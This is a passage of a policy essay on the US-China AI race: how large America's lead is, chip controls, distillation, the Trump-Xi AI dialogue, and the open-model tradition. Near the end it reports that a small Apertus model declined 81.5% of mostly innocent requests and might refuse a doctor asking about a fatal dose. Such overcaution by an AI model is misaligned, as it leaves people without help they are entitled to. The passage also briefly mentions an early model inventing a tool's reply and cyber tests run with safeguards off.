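In the November sequel, Amodei kept that combination and named China directly, but most of the essay is about American law. He wants a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help improve its successors. On China, he backs three bills (Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security) and argues that America's advantage is big enough to allow reasonable precautions, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

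The coalition side's main reply to Tegmark is that neither side dares to slow down in a close race, while a wide lead gives the careful side some room to do so. The 2013 formula supports this, since a D of zero leaves the leader no room for safety at any level of enmity above zero. The reply is right that a wider lead gives more room, and the next question is how much a realistic lead would give.

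### A lead buys no more time than its own length

Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment (making models reliably do what people intend). He saw little use for a pause in 2023, when models were too weak to show dangerous behaviour, but he calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

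The best Chinese open-weight model is about three months behind the best American model. If American companies stopped work and Chinese companies continued at the same speed, the lead would disappear in three months. If the Americans worked at half speed, the lead would last six months, but they would make three months' worth of progress in that time, so they would still gain only three months of extra time. Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months, but gaining a year or two of extra time would use up all of it, leaving the two sides level and with more dangerous models than before.

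The calculation is too pessimistic if Chinese progress depends on American progress. Laboratories that distill American models would have less to copy if American progress slowed, and tighter chip controls could slow them further. But if safety needs more than a year or two, the calculation is too optimistic. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) thinks that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead could cover, and that an international agreement is therefore probably essential.

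The United States may be three months ahead of China, but an American company with a domestic rival two weeks behind has only two weeks to spare. It can't use the country's full lead for safety work unless its domestic rivals slow down too. This is the best argument for Amodei's second step, and it applies whatever China does.

Being ahead does not make a company slow down either. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported on 5 November that Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as the year before. Later that month the company disclosed a training delay, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. It postponed a pretraining run, the long first stage of building a model, by six weeks while other research continued. It also promised to try a 14-day waiting period.

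Lifland estimated how much time such measures would gain. His figures are medians from a forecasting model, with wide uncertainty:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

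He estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The longer waiting period would use up most or all of the present lead if China didn't slow down as well. So a lead of today's size could allow roughly one measure of the kind Amodei proposes, but not the year or two he would like.

Lifland would put a joint slowdown first. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate one. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing, and work to slow China down. So even Lifland, a critic of Amodei, would keep the lead as a fallback. But an early pause would use up part of that lead before anyone knew whether China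 would agree.

### Has the pursuit of a lead made the race worse?

Amodei accepts part of the case against leading. He has long hoped that Anthropic's good practices would spread to other companies, which he calls a "race to the top". In the November essay he says a company can spread good practices from second place, but more powerfully from the lead, and he concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic draws other companies into a race for superintelligence as well as one for safer practices, and that the practices are still far from adequate.

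The evidence about races between countries is harder to interpret. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the Biden administration restricted China's access to chips and expertise partly because of a belief that the first country to build human-level AI would gain irreversible dominance. Fear of a race thus helped produce policies that Beijing could reasonably see as racing. American companies also stood to gain from talk of a race. Scale, which supplies data for AI, received a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022, for example.

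Chinese companies might still have moved quickly if Washington had left them alone. DeepSeek complained that it couldn't get enough chips, so a freer supply might well have made it faster. Controls can slow a rival's work and increase its determination at the same time.

Chinese reactions to the September essay give some idea of how seeking a lead affects hostility. Stan reported that China's commerce ministry called the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological ...", although its author was a company executive, not an American official. The state-run Global Times quoted Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, who objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to widen the lead over it. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. But public anger is a poor measure of what a government will do. Less than two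 weeks later, China's president agreed to new AI talks.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

American and Chinese negotiators discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The two governments agreed on a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and on the incident hotline that Amodei later welcomed. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) listed nothing else on AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) also reported that the countries would speed up separate work on military crisis communications.

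The governments used different names for the subject, but their promises were otherwise almost identical. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using President Trump's preferred term for AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the White House said both leaders had agreed on the wording. China's State Council called it an AI dialogue in a text that ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presented alongside the American one. On 11 November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the dialogue had begun.

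The hotline could matter if a swarm like OpenAI's attacked computers in the other country, whose government would have to decide quickly whether the attack was deliberate. But the hotline wouldn't slow either side's training. In September, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, had urged the two countries to go further by sharing their worries about loss of control and starting to discuss how to moderate the pace of development, though it didn't expect a treaty.

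The summit counts against the strongest claims of both camps. China agreed to talk even though the United States was already restricting chips and American companies were ahead, so seeking a lead hasn't ruled out cooperation. But the lead hasn't produced any Chinese commitment to limit AI either.

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that that would be difficult because China won't accept a slowdown that keeps it permanently in second place. They therefore want Washington to be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a deal that binds both countries. Under their proposal, the United States would bargain with its lead and would have to be willing to give some of it up. Amodei's combination of safety talks and firm export controls offers China much less.

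*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models another possible exchange, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency. The trailing country agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of being first are high, the bargain works only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. A coalition seeking this deal would need a lead large enough to bargain with, and it would have to share some of its technology with the country it had set out to exclude.

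## Can the lead be held?

Every use of a lead discussed so far, from gaining time for safety work to bargaining with China, depends on how large the lead is and how long it lasts. Analysts usually measure the lead as the time between a closed American model reaching some level of ability and a Chinese or open-weight model matching it. Most estimates for 2026 fall between two and eight months.

Two government bodies run their own tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) assesses Chinese models as they come out, as in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Epoch AI and Raschka instead use indexes that combine scores from many tests. All the models named in the table are Chinese.

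| Measured by | Published in 2026 | What the tests cover | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | May | Five fields, some private tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May | General ability | Best available each day, January to May | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | July | General ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
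| AISI | July | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days when the weights came out; 93 days by 3 December |

### Why the estimates differ

CAISI's eight-month figure comes partly from tests that DeepSeek couldn't have prepared for. CAISI assumes that a model is more likely to answer correctly the more its ability exceeds the question's difficulty, with a 50% chance when the two are equal. It finds the abilities that best fit all the results, then checks when American models reached the same level. DeepSeek V4 Pro came out level with OpenAI's GPT-5, which was about eight months old. On the tests DeepSeek had picked for its own report, V4 Pro looked only two months behind.

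The measured gap between open and closed models is larger on private tests than on public ones. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real software bugs, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79%. On PortBench, a software test that CAISI keeps private, they scored 44% and 60%. Developers can tune a model to a public test or accidentally train it on the answers. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models eight to ten months behind on private tests and four to six on public ones. Estimates for GLM-5.2 also depend on the choice of test. CAISI puts it about six months behind, while *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which relies on a published index, puts it 3.4 months behind.

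A model can also be close to the frontier overall but far behind in one skill. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026), which publishes one of the main indexes, ranked Moonshot's Kimi K3 third in the world, with 57 points against 60 for Claude Fable 5. The same month, British and American government testers asked Kimi K3 to build working attacks on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome. It scored 32%, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The top American models, tested with some safeguards switched off, averaged 76.2%, as Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The American models gained the ability to run arbitrary code through about 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 did so through none. Moonshot has since released a successor, so these results don't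 measure the gap as of December.

The measured gap can also depend on the length of the task. AISI found GLM-5.2 four months behind on 70 short cyber tasks, but nearly seven months behind on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI gives the second result less weight because it has fewer tests of that kind.

Epoch AI's average lag of four months between closed and open models depends on what counts as catching up. Its analysts resample their test scores many times and count an open model as matching an older closed one if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the samples, so a model that is probably a little worse can count as equal. Epoch AI reports that the average lag would be six months if the open model had to have the higher score outright.

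The lag also depends on which dates are compared. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights. His figure of 93 days runs from Fable 5.1's release to 3 December, and it will grow every day until someone publishes a better open model. But Moonshot was already selling hosted access to Kimi on 23 October, 52 days after Fable 5.1 came out, and must have had the finished model before that. A coalition worried about the Chinese government should care most about this shorter lag, because that government doesn't have to wait for the weights to be published.

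Nobody outside the laboratories can measure the gap between unreleased American and Chinese models. American companies hold back some of their strongest models, which makes the gap look smaller than it is. Anthropic believes Chinese laboratories are also starting to keep their best models private, which would make China look further behind than it is.

It is also unclear whether the gap is closing. AISI's July estimate of open models' cyber lag was shorter than the six to ten months it measured for models released between January and September 2025. But Epoch's estimate of the lag in general ability rose slightly, from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months in early 2026. Newspapers often report the gap as a percentage instead. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gave Bloomberg Intelligence's figure for June,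 and in October *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put the gap at about 3%. These percentages depend on the scale of the index and don't convert into months. On Raschka's index, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, 8% below Claude Fable 5.2's 368, on the same day that the lag was 93 days.

The best Chinese models are probably two or three months behind on general public tests, and were perhaps half a year behind on private or harder tests when government testers last published results. Both gaps are well short of the 12 to 24 month lead that Anthropic wants.

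### Chips, and the machines that make them

Anthropic expects hardware to produce the longer lead. Chinese companies can respond to chip controls by making their own chips, so the United States and its allies also restrict chipmaking equipment. The most advanced factories print circuits with machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, which China can't buy. Its chipmakers depend on older deep ultraviolet machines, which need more steps to print equally fine circuits. The extra steps raise costs and leave more faulty chips. Anthropic wants tighter limits on the older machines and their maintenance. AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed them data fast enough, and Chinese companies can't yet make it in large quantities.

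Anthropic cites an analysis of product roadmaps, which projects that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, but doesn't name its author. Roadmaps are plans, so a delay at either company would change these figures. The percentage would also halve if Huawei's output stayed the same and Nvidia's doubled, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that Huawei will produce less.

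Anthropic also cites "one study", which estimates that America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its controls. The Huawei figure implies a ratio of 25 to 1 in 2026. The two ratios are compatible because the Huawei figure compares the yearly output of two companies, while the study compares the compute two countries could use. China has other chipmakers, and its laboratories already own American chips.

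It isn't obvious how long a lead 11 times the compute would bring, but a developer can have that advantage in a training run and still be only months ahead. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ calculations to train GPT-5, about 11 times the 5.8 × 10²⁴ that Moonshot used to train Kimi K2.5. Yet Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and almost matched it on Epoch's index, with 148.2 points against 150.0. The comparison is rough because Epoch marks the GPT-5 estimate as speculative and the figures leave out the experiments before a final training run, where extra chips help a great deal. Moonshot may also have learned from American models.

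Money could widen the gap even if the controls didn't. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) treats the long-run contest between open and closed models as mainly economic, since revenue pays for the next round of investment. Z.ai, the maker of GLM-5.2, has doubled its revenue every year since 2022, but the $105 million it earned in 2025, according to CAISI, is still very little for a company trying to train frontier models. Publishing the weights also lets other companies sell access to the same model.

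### Smuggling, renting and copying

According to Anthropic, smuggled chips, rented foreign data centres and distillation account for much of China's ability to stay close behind. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the issue, so evidence from other sources deserves more weight.

The evidence of smuggling is fairly strong. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers containing advanced chips to China, though they still have to prove the charges. Trade data separately suggest that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia (Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The two sums may overlap, so it would be wrong to add them. Anthropic also cites American government and press reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model as of May on chips that the United States bans from sale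 to China.

Renting chips abroad, as Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly do in South-East Asia, can be legal, unlike smuggling. Anthropic groups the two together as "illicit and evasive", although it accepts that current controls don't cover renting. Congress could change the law, and renting would then be easier to stop than smuggling, because a data centre's owner can cut off a customer, while chips inside China are out of reach. The burden would fall partly on the countries that host the data centres, some of which a coalition would like to recruit.

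Distillation is the hardest of the three to measure from outside because the developers alleging it also hold the account records that would show who copied what. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all condemned the practice. Anthropic's best evidence comes from Chinese sources, which have less reason to exaggerate. An article in a state-owned outlet called distillation the "back door" on which Chinese laboratories depend, and a former ByteDance researcher said the laboratories use it to avoid building their own supplies of training data. Neither statement shows how much of any particular model's ability came from copying.

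The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model. According to The Decoder, the weak cyber results of Moonshot's Kimi K3 support him. A model distilled from one that refuses to write attacks would have few examples of them to learn from, which would explain the low scores. But the scores would also be low if Moonshot had put less effort into cyber skills, so they can't establish whether it distilled Anthropic's model.

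The White House has published a memo on distillation, and a House committee unanimously approved a bill against it. Anthropic wants Congress to state clearly that distillation attacks are illegal, which suggests that existing law leaves some doubt. Any company that sells access to the public would find it difficult to stop these attacks completely, because a question meant for distillation can look the same as an ordinary one. Anthropic also says that distilling well takes a lot of compute, so chip controls would make copying harder too.

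### Do controls slow China or teach it to manage without?

Critics argue that export controls push China to build its own chip industry instead of importing chips. A Chinese laboratory that can't buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei, which gives Huawei income and experience. The controls also give Chinese developers a reason to get more out of each chip. In a report summarised by ChinaTechNews, Bloomberg Intelligence analysts contrasted American laboratories that rely on plentiful Nvidia chips with Chinese companies that take a leaner approach and may give up some performance. The analysts wouldn't predict which approach would win.

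Some of that efficiency shows up in prices. AISI estimated that one attempt at its simulated network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Claude Opus 4.5. The two models got about equally far. Prices include profit margins, so they are only a rough guide to how much computing each model needs.

Anthropic replies that Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before the controls. The Made in China 2025 plan and a national fund for chipmakers both began years earlier, and after spending tens of billions of dollars, China still can't make the most advanced chips in quantity. Anthropic also quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company, who said that supplying restricted American chips to China would have a "huge, really huge" effect and dismissed the idea that imports would slow China's progress toward self-sufficiency. The executive's company would gain from those imports,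 but Chinese officials who call the controls futile also have a motive, since they want Washington to drop them.

Stewart describes research by Epoch that found China more exposed than the United States to disruption in the chip supply chain, so self-reliance is still some way off. Nobody can observe how fast Huawei would have grown without the controls, and the two sides may be describing different periods. Controls could deprive China of a great deal of compute in the 2020s and still leave it with a stronger chip industry in the 2030s. Amodei would find that trade-off acceptable because he expects the critical period to fall within the next few years, but someone who expects a longer contest would have more reason to worry about it.

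Both arguments count against combining strict controls on chips with loose controls on equipment. That policy would guarantee Chinese chipmakers customers while still letting them buy the machines they need to supply those customers. Anthropic itself says current gaps in equipment controls are speeding up Chinese self-sufficiency. Closing those gaps would require cooperation from allies such as the Netherlands, where ASML is based, which is one of the stronger practical reasons for a coalition.

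### What a few months are worth

A lead of a few months gives defenders some time to prepare. AISI describes the lag as a period in which people with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards. The benefit depends on who gets access and how fast they repair their software.

A model behind the frontier can still do harm. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists GLM-5.3 as six to seven months behind in cyber ability. It also cites an October report in which the same model turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the update. Because the fixes were already public, an attacker with GLM-5.3 didn't need a frontier model to find the flaws.

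A lead of a few months would help the coalition's diplomacy much less, because governments seldom agree on international rules that quickly. China also has little reason to make concessions for access to a model it can expect to match within months. Chips are a better bargaining tool, because China can't copy a chip factory the way it can copy a model, by training its own model on the answers.

The United States could also keep its advantage in compute after losing its advantage in models. Suppose both sides had equally good models that needed the same hardware, and the United States had 11 times as much of it. If the United States could run Amodei's 100 million AI workers, China could run about nine million. American companies could serve more customers and test more ideas, and the American military could search more software for flaws. But nine million AI workers could still design weapons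 or read many private messages. Chip controls that maintained this gap would limit how much China could do with powerful AI, but wouldn't prevent China from having it.

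## Where does the tradition of open access and open documentation come from, and what does it claim?

The case for broad access is older than the contest with China. It began with programmers who wanted to repair the software they used, and it reached AI through volunteers, publicly funded supercomputers and eventually large companies. Open documentation began separately, in research on bias, and its founders didn't ask anyone to give models away.

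### From free software to Apertus

In 1983 the American programmer Richard Stallman announced that he would write an operating system anyone could use and change. Software companies usually sold programs in a form that computers could run but people could hardly read, and kept the readable source code to themselves. Stallman's free software movement demanded four freedoms: to run a program for any purpose, to study and change it, to pass on copies, and to pass on changed versions. The Open Source Initiative later turned these ideas into a standard for licences. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward* explains that the standard calls for developers to share a program in the form a programmer would prefer for modifying it. For ordinary software, that form is the source code. An AI model has no single equivalent, because someone who wants to change it may need the weights,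 the training code or the data, depending on the change.

In 2020 EleutherAI, a group of volunteers who met on the chat service Discord, set out to reproduce GPT-3, a model that OpenAI offered only through hosted access. The group published a large text collection called the Pile and several models trained on it. The biggest had 20 billion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. EleutherAI had no data centre, so it used chips lent by Google and the cloud company CoreWeave.

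BLOOM, which the BigScience project released in July 2022, was a much bigger effort. More than 1,000 researchers from over 70 countries took part, many of them as volunteers. The model had 176 billion parameters, slightly more than GPT-3, and was trained on text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. French research agencies gave the project computing time worth about €3 million on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris, where the final training run took 117 days.

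BLOOM's licence broke with the free software tradition by banning certain uses, including giving medical advice and interpreting medical results. A health service that downloaded BLOOM would break the licence by using it to help doctors check diagnoses. The ban gave BigScience grounds to sue, but no technical way to stop anyone from running the model for a banned use.

Meta turned free downloads into a business strategy with Llama 2 in July 2023. It published the weights, withheld the training data, and required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. Most developers of strong downloadable models, including the Chinese ones, have since also released weights without the training data.

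A few institutions publish nearly everything. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, makes the Olmo models. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes versions with 7 and 32 billion parameters, which Ai2 released that November with their training data, code and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved at intervals during training). The paper also reports that an improved Olmo 3.1 followed in December. Ai2 has since built an experimental variant called Olmo Hybrid and, in October 2026, released new software for training larger models, but Olmo 3.1 is still its latest full set of language models.

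Apertus comes from two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. They released the first version in September 2025, in sizes of 8 and 70 billion parameters, after training it on 15 trillion tokens of text in more than 1,000 languages. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes the October 2026 version, which can also interpret images and sound. The team publishes the weights, data, code and training recipe, along with a charter for how the model should behave. A hospital that disagrees with one of the charter's principles can see what to change and retrain the model. The licence is standard open source, but users must accept an acceptable-use policy before they download the weights.

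Fully open models also come from outside democracies. K2 Think V2, from a university in Abu Dhabi, scored highest on a test of graduate-level science questions among the fully open reasoning models that Xu and colleagues compared. It answered 59.6% correctly, against 39.7% for Olmo 3.1 and 30.1% for the larger Apertus 1.5.

### How much does a developer have to publish?

*The Model Openness Framework* (2024) sorts releases into three classes by which of 17 components the developer has published. The Open Source Initiative sets a single standard that a release either meets or fails. In *Project Greenhouse* (2026), Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues propose a stricter test for what they call "fully open and sovereign" models.

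| Standard | What the developer has to publish |
|---|---|
| Model Openness Framework, Class III ("Open Model") | The final weights and design, a technical report, test results, and short documents describing the model and its data |
| Class II ("Open Tooling") | Everything in Class III, plus the code for training, testing and running the model, the test data, and supporting software |
| Class I ("Open Science") | Everything in Class II, plus a research paper, the training data, the code that prepared it, and checkpoints |
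| Open Source AI Definition | Weights, complete code and detailed information about the training data, with no limits on use |
| Lin and colleagues | Data, code and settings for every step of training, including the training of any earlier model it builds on |

Even Class III requires documentation, so a model released as a weights file with no explanation doesn't qualify for any class. BLOOM's developers documented it thoroughly but restricted its use, so it doesn't meet the Open Source Initiative's definition.

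The standards differ most on data. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Definition* requires information about the data, and the initiative's explanatory page, *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, adds all training data that the developer can legally share. Under that wording, a model trained on confidential patient records could qualify if the developer described them well enough, but it would not meet Class I, which requires the datasets themselves. BigDATAwire (2024) reported that the initiative's director, Stefano Maffulli, called the definition the result of a difficult journey and a starting point.

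Lin and colleagues represent training as a network in which each dataset or set of weights is a point, and each computation links its inputs to its outputs. A model passes if outsiders can follow every link back to public material. If a hospital adapted Llama and published every step, its model would still fail, because nobody outside Meta can rebuild Llama. Lin and colleagues admit that the tracing has to stop somewhere, and they accept widely used public collections as starting points, including one that Microsoft produced.

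### Datasheets, model cards and a transparency score

In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guessed people's gender from photographs. Error rates reached 35% for darker-skinned women but stayed under 1% for lighter-skinned men, a difference that the overall accuracy figures had hidden. That year Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset should come with a datasheet, like the ones manufacturers supply with electronic components. It would state why and how someone collected the data, what the data contain and which uses to avoid. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed similar documents for models, called model cards, which would describe a model's intended uses and limits and report its performance separately for different groups. A company could write both documents and still keep its model private.

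Researchers at Stanford and other universities now measure how much companies disclose. The latest edition of their index, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), covers 100 kinds of information, from the sources of training data to the effects of a model after release.

| Edition | Companies scored | Average out of 100 | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
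| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40.7 | 95 |

IBM has the highest score, 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney share the lowest, 14. The averages are hard to compare across years because the method and the set of companies changed. In 2024 the researchers let companies submit information they had never published, which accounts for much of that year's rise. In 2025 they replaced many of the questions and added companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. But some of the fall reflects less disclosure. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing and energy its training took, but in 2025 it did not. Companies disclose least about their training data, their compute, and how people use their models.

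Whether a company releases a model's weights is a poor guide to how well it documents the model, as two companies' flagship models show. Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, but it scored only about 30 for transparency, half its 2024 result. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, keeps the weights of its flagship model but scored about 73, calculated from the figures Wan and colleagues give for the three most transparent companies. Both companies prepared their own disclosure reports, so the gap isn't due to researchers having to search for one company's information themselves. A customer can therefore have Llama's weights and still know little about its data. Writer's documentation is incomplete, but customers can learn much more from it than from Meta's, even without the model's weights.

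Among developers of open-weight models, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 points, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. Wan and colleagues conclude that disclosure mostly reflects how much a company cares about it. The type of customer may also matter, because the three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses.

### The July 2026 letter

The open letter from Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", appeared on 24 July 2026, while Washington was considering restrictions on Chinese models. According to Fortune (2026), Nvidia's Jensen Huang shared it in his first post on X, arguing against a possible ban. The 25 original signatories included model developers such as Meta, Mistral and IBM, the security company CrowdStrike, the defence contractor Palantir and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*,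 counted 235 signatories by 2 August. The longer list includes SpaceX and EleutherAI but not Ai2, which published its own statement on the day the letter appeared. That statement praised open weights but argued for releasing the data and code too.

The letter Microsoft posted begins with the open-source pioneers of the 1980s and says their software now supports most of the internet. It predicts that open weights will do the same for AI. It also defends distillation as a normal technique, but acknowledges that unlawful copying of closed models needs a targeted response.

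The signatories concede that weights are "beyond the original developer's control" after release, so a developer cannot recall a dangerous model or make users install a correction. They answer that to simulate attacks and find weaknesses, defenders need models as good as the attackers'.

This is a good reason to give defenders strong models, but it doesn't show that everyone should be able to download them. A security team can use a hosted model to search for bugs. Downloading matters more to teams that can't send confidential code to another company, or whose legitimate work looks so much like an attack that a hosted model refuses it. But publishing a model also gives it to attackers, and the letter doesn't estimate which side gains more.

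The signatories also warn that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, since those models can be breached or can fail in ways outsiders don't notice. They say AI safety "may depend" on letting more people test models, and support this by comparing AI with open-source software. The comparison works well for the freedom to run and adapt a model without permission, but less well for repairs. A programmer can read the faulty line in a program and send the author a correction. Someone who sees a model give dangerous medical advice can't find a faulty line among its billions of numbers, and correcting the model usually means training it further.

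James Landay, who directs Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, agreed with the letter's opposition to restrictions but thought its demands were too modest. In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026), he called releases that provide only weights "open distribution". He wants developers to meet the Model Openness Framework's highest class, though he would accept a thorough, auditable account of the data in place of the data itself. He also wants universities to build leading models, which could bring institutes like his more funding. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, complained that self-interest on every side had taken over the debate.

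### Scrutiny and science need more than the weights

The best evidence for full openness is research that would have been impossible with weights alone. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) lists several studies that used Olmo. In one, researchers at Arb Research and several universities searched Olmo 3's training data for paraphrased copies of test questions and used the model's checkpoints to track the effect of those copies. They found that such copies can make a model seem to have improved more than it has. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with the tests it reports, so outsiders can't check for the same problem in most leading models.

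Another group used Olmo 3 and a search engine for its training text to study how models reason about drug names, a question that would interest a health service. Ai2 selected these examples to promote its approach, but the studies show what researchers can do with a model's training data.

Scientists outside AI use the checkpoints too. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) compares the inner workings of a language model with human brain activity as the model learns. This required checkpoints from throughout training, because the finished weights would have shown only the end of the process. The researchers chose Olmo 2 because Ai2 had released enough checkpoints. They used ten, ranging from one billion to about four trillion tokens of training, and then repeated the work with EleutherAI's Pythia models to make sure the result wasn't peculiar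 to Olmo.

Reproducing an entire model is much harder, because it takes computing power as well as published instructions. Lin and colleagues managed it on a small scale, training a model from scratch on public data to rank search results by relevance. They ran most of their experiments on a handful of chips and published everything another group would need to repeat the work. Most universities couldn't retrain the larger Apertus, but they can start from its checkpoints and test individual steps.

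Outsiders can find faults even when they have less information. About 50 engineers and experts from 15 organisations tested the weights a month before Apertus 1.5 was released. One company, OnPrem.ai, found that an early version of the larger model sometimes called an outside program for information and then made up the program's reply. The Apertus team corrected the settings before release. The case shows that outside testing works, but not that it requires publication, because a closed developer could have arranged the same kind of test by giving selected partners access.

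Open data also lets people rule out explanations for a fault. Answers from Apertus 1.5 sometimes name another company as its maker, especially in less common languages. Its developers searched the data from the later stages of training and found nothing that would cause this. They suspect that the fault comes from AI-written text elsewhere in the training material, and anyone can now test that explanation.

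These examples are direct evidence that openness helps scrutiny and reproducible science, but they are only examples. None of the sources compares how many serious faults outsiders find in open and closed models, so the letter's broader claim that openness makes AI safer still depends on the analogy with software.

### Languages that companies neglect

Supporters of open models say communities can adapt them to languages and needs that large companies ignore. Xu and colleagues tested this by asking human raters to compare translations without knowing which model had produced them. Sursilvan is a variety of Romansh, a national language of Switzerland, and Bärndütsch is the German dialect of Bern. EuroLLM and Ministral are European models that a Swiss office might otherwise choose. Scores run from 0 to 100.

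| Translation | Apertus 1.0 8B | Apertus 1.5 8B | EuroLLM 22B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to Sursilvan | 51.8 | 77.1 | 3.5 | 0.0 |
| English to Bärndütsch | 35.0 | 34.2 | 15.0 | 5.0 |
| English to Croatian | 96.9 | 95.0 | 98.1 | 93.8 |
| English to Hindi | 75.5 | 69.5 | 75.9 | 67.3 |

The Sursilvan result is strong evidence that local work is effective. Between the two versions, the developers gave Apertus extra training on varieties of Romansh, and its score rose by 25 points while the other models remained almost useless. The raters came from the authors and their professional contacts, which could have introduced some bias, but hardly enough to explain a difference of more than 70 points. Between the same versions, however, Apertus got slightly worse at Bärndütsch and clearly worse at Hindi.

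This kind of adaptation requires a model's weights but not necessarily its original training data. Another group could have trained a Chinese or American open-weight model on the same Romansh texts, and might have got a better translator. Full openness gives the Swiss more insight into their model and its sources, but on a test of knowledge about Switzerland, the smaller Apertus scored 64.6%, while a similarly sized model from Alibaba's Qwen series scored 67.9%.

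Other governments and research groups are doing similar work. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) describes AI Singapore, a state-funded programme that builds open models for South-East Asian languages. Researchers in Denmark are building on Ai2's FlexOlmo design, which Ai2 says helps institutions pool expertise without pooling sensitive data. Hospitals could use this design to improve a shared model while keeping patient records on their own computers.

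The best-documented models are also fairly weak, which is a problem for a health service. With its reasoning mode off, the larger Apertus answered 32.1% of the graduate-level science questions correctly, only a little better than guessing among four options. Google's much smaller open-weight Gemma 4 got 72.1%. The smaller Apertus also became very cautious in the final stages of training. It then declined 81.5% of a set of requests that look harmful but are mostly innocent, up from 3.6% earlier, so it might well refuse to answer a doctor who asks about a fatal dose.

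### Competition among hosts, and among developers

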